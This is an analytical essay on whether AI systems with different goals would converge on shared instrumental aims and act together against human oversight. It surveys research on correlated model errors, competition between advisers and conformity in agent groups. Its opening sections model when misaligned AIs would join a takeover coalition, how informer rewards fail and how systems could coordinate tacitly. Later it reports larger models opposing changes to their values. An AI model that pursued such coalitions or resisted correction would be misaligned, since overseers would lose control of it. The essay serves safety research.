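Suppose one AI system's final goal is to prove theorems, another's is to make paperclips and a third's is to fill the world with music. Money and computing power would help all three, and none could achieve its goal after people had switched it off or changed that goal. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown or modification are therefore instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to similar instrumental goals.

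AI systems whose final goals average out can still push in the same direction if they share instrumental goals. Suppose each of 1,000 systems puts 0.4 units of effort into weakening human oversight and 0.6 into a final goal that points in its own random direction. The efforts against oversight add up to 400 units. The efforts toward final goals mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.6 × √1,000, or 19 units, in some direction. Anyone who measured only the final goals would see random variation and miss the systems' combined effect on oversight.

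Some instrumental goals give AI systems a reason to cooperate, while others make them compete. Every system gains freedom if oversight disappears, but a processor that one system uses is unavailable to the others. Systems with unrelated goals might therefore cooperate until they had escaped human control and then fight over resources, when their conflict would do little to help people.

How much a system gains from pursuing instrumental goals also depends on its final goal. A system whose only goal is to answer a question within an hour, using the computer it already has, gains little from long-term power. Drexler's plan relies on systems with such limited tasks. The argument that systems with different goals would push in a common direction applies best to systems whose goals reach far into the future and always benefit from more resources.

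### When joining a coalition pays

A simple model shows what such systems would have to weigh. Suppose k systems could form a coalition against human control, with probability q of success. If they succeed, they divide all resources equally, and if they fail, they get nothing. Under human rule each system has a share s. A system that values resources in proportion to their amount joins if

q/k > s.

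With 10 systems, a 50% chance of success and a 1% share under human rule, every system joins, because joining gives each an expected share of 0.5/10, or 5%. The formula doesn't include the systems' final goals. Wanting resources is enough reason to join, even though each system wants them for a different purpose.

Having more systems may not make joining a coalition less attractive. With more than 50 systems q/k falls below 1%, but the share that each system has under human rule would probably fall too. If all the AI systems together have 10% of resources however many there are, joining is the better option whenever q is above 10%. Having more systems does reduce what people must offer a member to betray the coalition. If one informer is enough to stop it, they need only offer slightly more than q/k, which is 5% of all resources with ten systems and 0.05% with a thousand.

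An offer to reward an AI for informing on a coalition is worth less if the coalition might win anyway. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares using AIs to check each other to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This stops working once the sociopaths can take the chest.

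In the model, let q′ be the coalition's chance of success after one member has informed on it. The informer collects the reward r only if people stay in control, so a member does better by informing if r(1 − q′) > q/k.

| Chance of success for ten systems | Chance after one informs | Smallest reward that works, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 94% | 158% |

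In the last row, even an offer of everything would fail, so rewards for informers are most useful early on, when a single defection can still ruin a plot. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the temptation would peak if AI systems were about to help people build an aligned superintelligence, because misaligned systems would then lose their last chance of power. In the model, their expected share under human rule would then fall towards zero.

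If limited resources can satisfy the systems' goals, the result shifts in people's favour. The table gives the chance of success a system with a 1% share would need before it would gamble on getting 10%.

| How the system values resources | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | above 10% |
| In proportion to the square root of the amount | above 32% |
| Fully satisfied by 1% | no chance is high enough |

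Giving AI systems goals that take few resources to satisfy might therefore protect people even if the goals were wrong. This protection would fail if only some of the systems had such goals and the others were strong enough to act without their help.

Distrust is a less reliable deterrent. A system stays out if it thinks its partners are less than 20% likely to give it the promised tenth, because joining is then worth under 1%. But it may instead expect the winners to fight until one of them has everything, with each equally likely to win. The first system in the table values a one-in-ten chance of everything as much as a certain tenth, so the prospect of betrayal does not deter it unless the fighting would destroy a lot or it expects to be weaker than the others.

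Fear of losing can lead a system to stay out of a plot or to join it. A system might care more about keeping its 1% than about gaining the other 9%, but at even odds it would have to weigh losses more than nine times as heavily as gains to stay out. It might also fear that the others will act without it. If nine others have a 45% chance of success and would leave it nothing, its 1% is worth only 0.55% on average, so rumours of a plot make staying loyal less valuable.

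A system's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. A system that rebels alone, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of seizing everything, would do better to keep its 1%, so no rebellion begins if none of them expects one. They all join if they all expect the others to. Systems that reason alike might coordinate tacitly, by forming the same expectation without communicating. Differences in how systems reason could therefore protect people even if differences in their final goals did not.

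Differences among the systems also make leaks more likely, just as 20 independent agents are more likely than 20 identical ones to reveal a shared secret. This supports Drexler if one leak is enough to stop the plot.

### Competition to influence a user

AI systems that can affect the world only by advising people face different incentives. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition between misaligned advisers can serve a user almost as well as one perfectly aligned adviser. The main condition is that the user's utility (a numerical measure of how much they want each outcome) is close to some weighted mixture of the advisers' utilities, with no negative weights.

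In one example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each system aims to help patients recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Since each drug has only one maker, the biases cancel out when the systems' goals are averaged, and the average matches what the doctor wants.

Suppose a traveller cares equally about comfort and safety, with weights of (1, 1). Three AI agents have weights of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), so the first cares only about comfort, the second only about safety and the third about neither. Their average is (1, 1), the same as the traveller's weights, so any change that is bad for the traveller is bad for at least one agent. A plan with one more unit of comfort and 1.2 fewer units of safety leaves the traveller 0.2 worse off. The first agent gains 3, but the second loses 3.6 and has a reason to warn the traveller.

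A common shift can remove this protection, depending on its direction. Adding (2, 2) to every agent gives (5, 2), (2, 5) and (2, 2). The traveller's (1, 1) is outside the triangle that these agents form, but the benefit remains because the theorem allows the weights to be rescaled. The third agent wants what the traveller wants, but twice as strongly. Adding (4, 0) instead gives (7, 0), (4, 3) and (4, 0). Every agent then cares more about comfort than safety, and no mixture of them matches the traveller. The less safe plan gives the agents gains of 7, 0.4 and 4, so none of them has a reason to warn about it.

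In the proof, one agent hypothetically switches to giving the user perfectly helpful advice. Under the theorem's conditions, the user would then do equally well whichever agent switched. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, so none would gain from this switch. Averaging the agents' gains with the mixture's weights shows that the user wouldn't gain much either. If the mixture matches the user's utility to within ε for every outcome, the user loses at most 2ε compared with having an aligned adviser. With utilities between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1.

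The theorem makes strong assumptions. Each agent fixes its rules for answering in advance, as a company does when it releases a trained model. The user knows these rules, talks privately with every agent, draws the right conclusions and acts on them. A single aligned agent must also be able to tell the user enough to identify the best action. Collina and colleagues proved that this last requirement is unnecessary if the user tests all the agents and then relies only on the best one. They describe their analysis as highly stylised and note that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games.

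A Nash equilibrium also requires only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. If several agents could make a binding agreement, the theorem would not rule out one that benefited them at the expense of the user and the other agents. A takeover also breaks the theorem's main condition. If every agent would gain from escaping human control and the user would lose, no mixture of the agents' utilities can match the user's. The theorem and the coalition model are compatible because they cover different situations. Competition helps when the agents' interests conflict on the matters where they might harm the user, but instrumental goals may give them common interests on those matters.

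Independent errors make the mixture condition easier to meet because they average out as agents are added, while an error that all the agents share does not. In a case with ten possible actions and ten states of the world, each agent's utility might equal the user's on average but vary independently. By the paper's formula, about 415 such agents are enough to match the user's utility to within 0.1, with 95% probability.

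To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate films under 100 differently worded instructions and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted mixture had about 71% less squared error than the best single version, but the simple average did worse than the best single version. This would be expected if the versions, which all came from language models, shared errors. The researchers chose the weights using known human ratings. The theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, but checking the condition for a new task would require such data.

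They also computed equilibria for small games with up to six agents. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. Adding a second agent often improved the user's outcome substantially. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the analysis to many users who want different things.

All these results assume that the agents' goals are fixed, but competition may change them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which training language models to win customers, votes or online engagement made them misaligned. If persuasion succeeds in every market, competing developers will push their models in the same direction, which may remove the benefit of having several models.

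Agents with different goals can also exploit the same weakness in a user. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models online markets where AI agents shop for consumers and finds that firms at different levels of the market can together harm consumers without an agreement. Their coordination comes from "aligned incentives around a shared vulnerability", such as a shopping agent's tendency to favour products in certain positions on a list. Making the shopping agents better aligned reduced the harm only modestly.

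### A deliberately diverse population

Hector Zenil of King's College London and several colleagues have proposed making AI systems different on purpose. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) calls this "agentic neurodivergence". Some systems might follow strict rules, others might maximise welfare, and others might seek truth or novelty. If one began to behave harmfully, the rest could counterbalance it.

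They start by claiming that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop. The group argues that the behaviour of a sufficiently general AI system is unpredictable for the same reason, so nobody can guarantee its alignment. But people can still prove things about particular programs, and a system may be safe enough even if nobody can prove that it is perfectly aligned. The same argument also implies that nobody could guarantee that the members of the proposed population would keep one another in check.

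An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), states that the probability of all the agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially with their number if their objectives are "orthogonal", or unrelated. That would be true if the agents failed independently, but systems with unrelated objectives can still share training data, security flaws or instrumental goals that make them fail together. The same paper suggests that similarities between the models it tested may come from shared biases in their training data. If one harmful system can do serious damage before the others react, adding independent systems increases the danger.

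To test the proposal, the researchers ran ten debates on ethical subjects such as euthanasia and the exploitation of natural resources, and analysed 1,029 comments. In one set-up, a human expert tried to provoke commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude. In the other, the researchers used two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to provoke other open models. The open models' comments formed more than 12 clusters of meaning, against about five for the commercial models, and the open models changed their opinions much more often.

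The researchers interpret this variety as resilience, but they measured changes in wording, tone and opinion, not whether any system prevented another from doing harm. The two set-ups also differed in the models, the number of provocateurs and whether the provocateur was human, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of diversity.

However, two open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs, which suggests that easily influenced systems may spread harmful views instead of correcting them. Several models objected to TinyLlama's extreme proposals, such as having AI govern people to protect the environment, but only Qwen strongly opposed Mistral-OpenOrca.

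King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) says that the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they were already misaligned. That is plausible, but the published results concern how provocateurs moved other models away from their usual views. A more direct test would give one agent a harmful goal and the means to pursue it, then compare how often a group of varied models and a group of copies of one model stopped it.

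## Measurements of random error within models and shared error between them

A varied group of AI systems might stop a harmful member more often than a group of copies would, but this depends partly on how often its members fail together. Researchers have mostly measured this with questions that have known answers, so it is clear when a system is wrong. Some ask one model the same question many times to see how much its instances differ, and others compare the mistakes of different models.

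### One model answering many times

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so two instances of it can answer the same question differently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used these differences to study how AI systems fail. A system might consistently pursue a wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

They treat repeated attempts by one model as the population and split the model's error on each question into squared bias (the square of the shift common to all attempts) and variance (the scatter among them).

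Suppose a question has four options and A is right. One way to score an attempt is to write it as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and take the squared distance from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Answers over many attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
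| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The last two models are equally accurate, but one makes a particular mistake more often than any other, while the other spreads its mistakes evenly. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence. They mainly used a related formula based on probabilities, and found similar patterns with the squared version.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations relevant to safety. In every setting, the random share of the models' error was larger when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

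Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random. A blog post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, points out that the questions could still be responsible, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more answers than a short one. In that case we would learn little about the models from the result, but instances would still vary more in their answers when they reason for longer.

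As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less random on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed equally random or became slightly more random on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The larger of these networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so variance, the random part, made up a larger share of the remaining error.

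When the researchers averaged several attempts by o4-mini at each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. For the last model in the table, averaging 32 attempts would cut the variance from 0.72 to about 0.02 and leave the squared bias at 0.48. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical for agents, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

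### What the random share leaves out

The blogger RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence is only a ratio. Suppose a new version of the last model in the table cuts the squared bias to 0.01 and the variance to 0.09. Its error-incoherence rises from 60% to 90%, even though both kinds of error have fallen sharply. But a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

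RobertM also thought the results on model size tended to support the opposite conclusion. In Google's Gemma 3 family, errors became less random with size on four of five groups of questions. In the bowl test, the small networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, which is different from having a different target.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it. He still defended the paper, arguing that mostly random error would be preferable because a model's unintended goals would then differ between instances and over time. That seems right for harms that need many instances to push in the same direction, but it is less reassuring where one instance can do serious damage alone.

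Sohl-Dickstein also argued that the method applies to deceptive systems, because a system that consistently pursues a hidden goal has high bias. But if the system behaves well in every test and pursues its goal only afterwards, the tests will record neither bias nor variance.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that measuring bias requires a well-defined right answer, which limits what they can conclude about open-ended or hidden goals. They also believe that training for their tasks rewarded roughly what developers wanted. They worry that where training rewards something else, the resulting error will come to dominate as models get better at doing what training rewards. Every instance of a model would share that error, and so might other developers' models if their training had the same flaw.

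### Different models, same wrong answers

Averaging different models' answers can reduce the bias that remains after averaging one model's attempts, but only if the models' biases differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. For each pair, the study measured how often the two models chose the same option when both were wrong. It excluded questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being correct.

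| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford University | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Chance agreement is one third on HELM because each question has three wrong options. It is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options. Observed agreement is about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face, so the two results are closer than they look.

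These chance figures assume that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, but many questions have one tempting wrong option. If one of three wrong options accounted for 76% of errors and the others for 12% each, two unrelated models that both erred would still pick the same wrong option about 61% of the time (0.76² + 2 × 0.12²). Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models.

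Kim and colleagues then looked at which pairs of models agreed most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a basic architecture about 8. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 percentage points, and accuracy mattered more. They estimate that two HELM models from different developers agree on about 74% of their joint errors if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

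A developer's name may also be a poor guide to a model's ancestry. Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, and Google's text-unicorn gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

They also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Not all of this difference is harmful, because firms that judged applicants perfectly would also agree on whom to reject.

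Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors become more alike as models become more accurate. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would share a wrong answer on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

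Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, to limit the effect of shared ancestry. The more accurate models were more similar on two large sets of questions, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The similarity measure also treats all wrong options as equally likely. The answers came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

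A model is a worse judge of another model when the two make similar errors. When Qwen2.5-72B marked answers without an answer key, it accepted 71% of those from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

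### Forecasting errors and patterns in text

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the three models were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent systems. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the correlations.

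These figures overstate how alike the models are, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters who know nothing about the events independently guess numbers around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15, for events that happen half the time. Their guesses are uncorrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.92. Averaging their guesses would help very little because neither can predict the events, not because they share a bias.

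The models' average errors are better evidence of a common shift, because all three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro suggests that models inherited human biases from their training data. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases varied across subjects much as the models' did, although this comparison covered only five subjects.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared failures from ordinary text. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. Two answers that compress to 1,000 bytes each have many patterns in common if they compress to 1,500 bytes together, and few if they compress to 1,900. Tieman and Markou adjusted for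 differences that came only from how often each character appeared.

They then compared these distances with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Because some wrong answers are common across models, they estimated chance agreement for each pair from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided on the same question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.09 for those with the least similar.

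Models whose texts differed more tended to fail together less. After allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the rank correlation between textual distance and shared failure averaged −0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks, and it was negative on all ten sets. Similarity in meaning alone did not predict which models would fail together, so two models that phrase similar ideas differently can still be a better pair than that similarity suggests.

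### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. In their experiment, 27 programmers from two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment.

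*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that separately written programs can fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 25 inputs in a million. Instead they fail together on 2,500, even though neither programmer influenced the other. Giving every AI model a separate ancestor would not prevent shared failures of this kind.

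Ron and colleagues replaced the programmers with coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed an entry test of 200 cases. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

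Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in a group can easily outvote. Voting did much less to correct the shared mistake. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, almost as many as the worst group's 419.

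*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

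In this study, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of the trend that Kim and Goel found. Nogueira and colleagues used a different measure, counting two programs as failing together if they failed the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed. Twelve models are also too few to overturn the trend on multiple-choice questions, but that trend may not extend to programming.

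### Random between attempts, shared between models

Random error within a model and shared error between models can both be large, because they are different parts of the total error. Suppose a model's deviation on a question is the sum of three independent parts. One is common to all models and has a variance of 3, another is particular to the model and has a variance of 1, and the last changes with every attempt and has a variance of 4. Half of the expected squared error is then random, as in a "hot mess", and three quarters of the rest is common to every model.

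| What somebody averages | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One attempt by one model | 8 |
| Many attempts by one model | 4 |
| One attempt by each of many models | 3 |

Hägele and colleagues compared the part of a model's error that changes between attempts with the part that stays the same. Studies of different models measure how much of the second part the models share. Most errors can therefore be random even if models share their mistakes, and using several models may add little to what repeated attempts by one model already achieve.

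### From shared errors to shared values

Models from different developers make the same mistakes far more often than they would by simple chance, as Hubinger's homogeneity argument suggests. The inductive biases Hubinger pointed to could cause this similarity, but so could overlapping training data, undisclosed shared ancestry or hard questions.

Wrong answers are also only indirect evidence about goals. A model may get a question wrong because it lacks the knowledge, and a model with a harmful goal may answer every question correctly. Two models with the same harmful goal may make different mistakes because they know different things. Shared errors are relevant to goals mainly because some of their likely causes, such as overlapping training data, could also shape goals.

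Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured preferences more directly. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From these choices they estimated each model's utility for every outcome, where a larger difference in utility meant a more reliable preference. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test had utilities more similar to one another's, including across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data causes this convergence, but they did not test it.

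Part of the trend could come from measurement error, because larger models also chose more consistently. Suppose noise accounts for half the variation in estimated utilities for each of two small models, and a tenth for each of two large models. Even if all four models had identical underlying preferences, the correlation between the estimates would be about 0.5 for the small pair and 0.9 for the large pair. Preferences would then appear to converge as models get larger.

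Successful training would also make models' values more alike, because developers want many of the same things from them, so convergence need not mean shared misalignment. Mazeika and colleagues found, reassuringly, that more capable models showed less preference for outcomes that gave AI coercive power. They also found, worryingly, that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values. Avoiding such changes is one of the instrumental goals that could give systems with different final goals a common interest. The researchers stress that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

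A model's stated preferences may also differ from its behavior. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they chose the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time, so the estimates still did not predict many of their choices.

Newer tests show that a model's apparent values can vary a lot. Hägele and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about its own disconnection. On open-ended safety questions, models' answers varied more when they reasoned for longer. These questions had no agreed right answer, so the researchers could measure how much the answers varied but not any error they had in common. Training can also magnify small differences, as it did in Zhong's self-scoring runs, although commercial developers often reward similar behaviour.

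## Experiments with groups of interacting AI agents

When AI models interact, they can copy, persuade and rely on one another. This may make their errors more alike than when they are tested separately, and a group may fail in ways that none of its members would alone. Most of the evidence comes from small simulated groups.

### Making the same choice without communicating

Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and win a prize only if they name the same one. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often name 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points, and they allow people to coordinate without communicating. In the coalition model, AI systems that form the same expectation could similarly rebel together without exchanging a message.

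Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. In one version players simply pick an option, and in another they try to pick the same option as an unseen partner. The score is the chance that two players match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1, and players who always match score 5 on a question with five options.

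| Players | Amsterdam, picking freely | Amsterdam, trying to match | Nottingham, picking freely | Nottingham, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Three Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Two Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People's choices matched only slightly more often than chance when they chose for themselves, and far more often when they tried to match. The models matched almost as often when they weren't trying to as when they were, so most of their coordination seems to come from shared tendencies rather than from predicting a partner's choice. More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then used an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled.

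Suppose 65% of systems choose the most popular of five options and the rest split evenly among the other four. Two systems would make the same choice about 45% of the time, close to the Llama models' Amsterdam score. If 20 such systems choose independently, a majority picks the popular option 88% of the time, but all 20 pick it only about 2 times in 10,000. A tendency this strong could decide a vote, but it is too weak for a plan that fails if even one system chooses differently.

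The closest the study comes to comparing copies with different models is its comparison of single families with a mixture. Models of one family matched more often than a mixture of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models. The mixture kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions and did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. (The paper's text says that people also beat single families at matching in Nottingham, which doesn't fit the Llama score in its own table.)

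Different options may stand out to models and to people. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. People who oversee AI systems may therefore fail to predict which option the systems will converge on. Telling the models to choose like someone from the right city raised their scores to human levels or above, so a shared instruction can supply a focal point that training did not.

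Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players divide discs on a board without communicating. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Two people earned about 51 points between them, while GPT-oss-120B paired with a person's recorded choices earned about 61. Two players who each claimed everything lost about 42. The model gave up some discs to avoid costly disputes, as systems with different goals would have to do to divide the gains from a coalition. But the stakes were points in a game, and the model's partner was a person.

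### How contact can create a shared bias

In the matching games, the models' similarities existed before they played. *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed that interaction can create new ones. Agents repeatedly met and tried to settle on the same name for something. Whole populations adopted a common name without anyone directing them, and they strongly favoured some names even when agents tested alone showed no preference.

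A small asymmetry in how agents react to one another could produce this. Suppose agents first choose between names A and B with equal probability, but after a failed match, 60% of those that chose A keep it, compared with 50% of those that chose B. After 100 failed matches, 110 of the 200 agents would use A and 90 would use B. Agents using A would then meet more partners who agree with them, so the lead would grow. A test of one agent would miss the asymmetry because it appears only after a disagreement.

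*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), a follow-up from the same research group, found that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse biases, depending on the number of agents. *More different when AI agents work together, study suggests*, from the university City St George's, describes a reversal in which Llama agents choosing between the words "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight" individually but settled on "gay" in groups of six or more. A developer who tested only groups of up to five would have predicted the wrong result for larger ones. For every model and pair of words, outcomes became more predictable as groups grew, until they were practically certain at sizes ranging from two agents to about ten thousand. Interaction turned random variation among agents into a shared shift, without anyone selecting or copying agents.

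### When a group gets stuck

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, determined when seeing each other's opinions can keep a group of agents in a position they would not normally choose. Each group consisted of 50 instances of one model, and each instance held one of two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At every step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

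Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nearly all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *h* is the model's own bias towards the first opinion, and β is its conformity, or how sharply it responds to the majority. Here is what the formula implies when β is 2.

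| Bias *h* | Chance of choosing the first opinion when the others are evenly split | Outcome if every agent starts with the second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | About 97% keep the second opinion |
| 0.3 | 77% | Nearly all move to the first opinion |

In the first row, a group that starts evenly split ends with about 99% of its agents holding the first opinion. Although each agent leans only slightly to one side, the same agents can therefore reach near-unanimity on either side, depending on the group's initial split.

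A group can get stuck only if β is above 1 and the bias *h* is below √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This limit is 0.14 when β is 1.5, 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3, so stronger conformity can hold a group against a stronger bias. To check the formula, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 pairs of opinions for each model and started groups with 95% of agents on the side the model normally opposes. The groups stayed there when the bias was below the limit and moved back when it was above.

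Google's Gemma 3 27B shows both outcomes. When its agents started evenly split on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, they always settled on self-identification. When 70% started in favor of biological sex, some groups settled on that instead, and when 90% did, virtually all groups did. But on energy, groups always returned to renewables. Gemma groups can get stuck on the initial majority's opinion for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a version of ChatGPT. Larger models tended to conform more.

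A temporary influence can also have a lasting effect on a group. De Marzo and colleagues temporarily added agents that never changed their opinion. Where the formula allowed two stable positions, a large enough minority of these agents could move the group from one to the other, and the group stayed there after they left. Each remaining agent would still have given its usual answer if asked alone, so individual testing would not have revealed the change.

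In this study, a "misaligned" group is one that holds a position opposed to the one it would reach from an even start, whether or not the position it holds is good. The same conformity could keep a group on a sensible position that its members' own bias would lead them to abandon. The set-up also encouraged conformity, because agents saw almost nothing except a list of other agents' opinions. Agents working on a real task would have evidence to weigh against the majority. Changing the wording of the prompt moved some opinion pairs across the limit.

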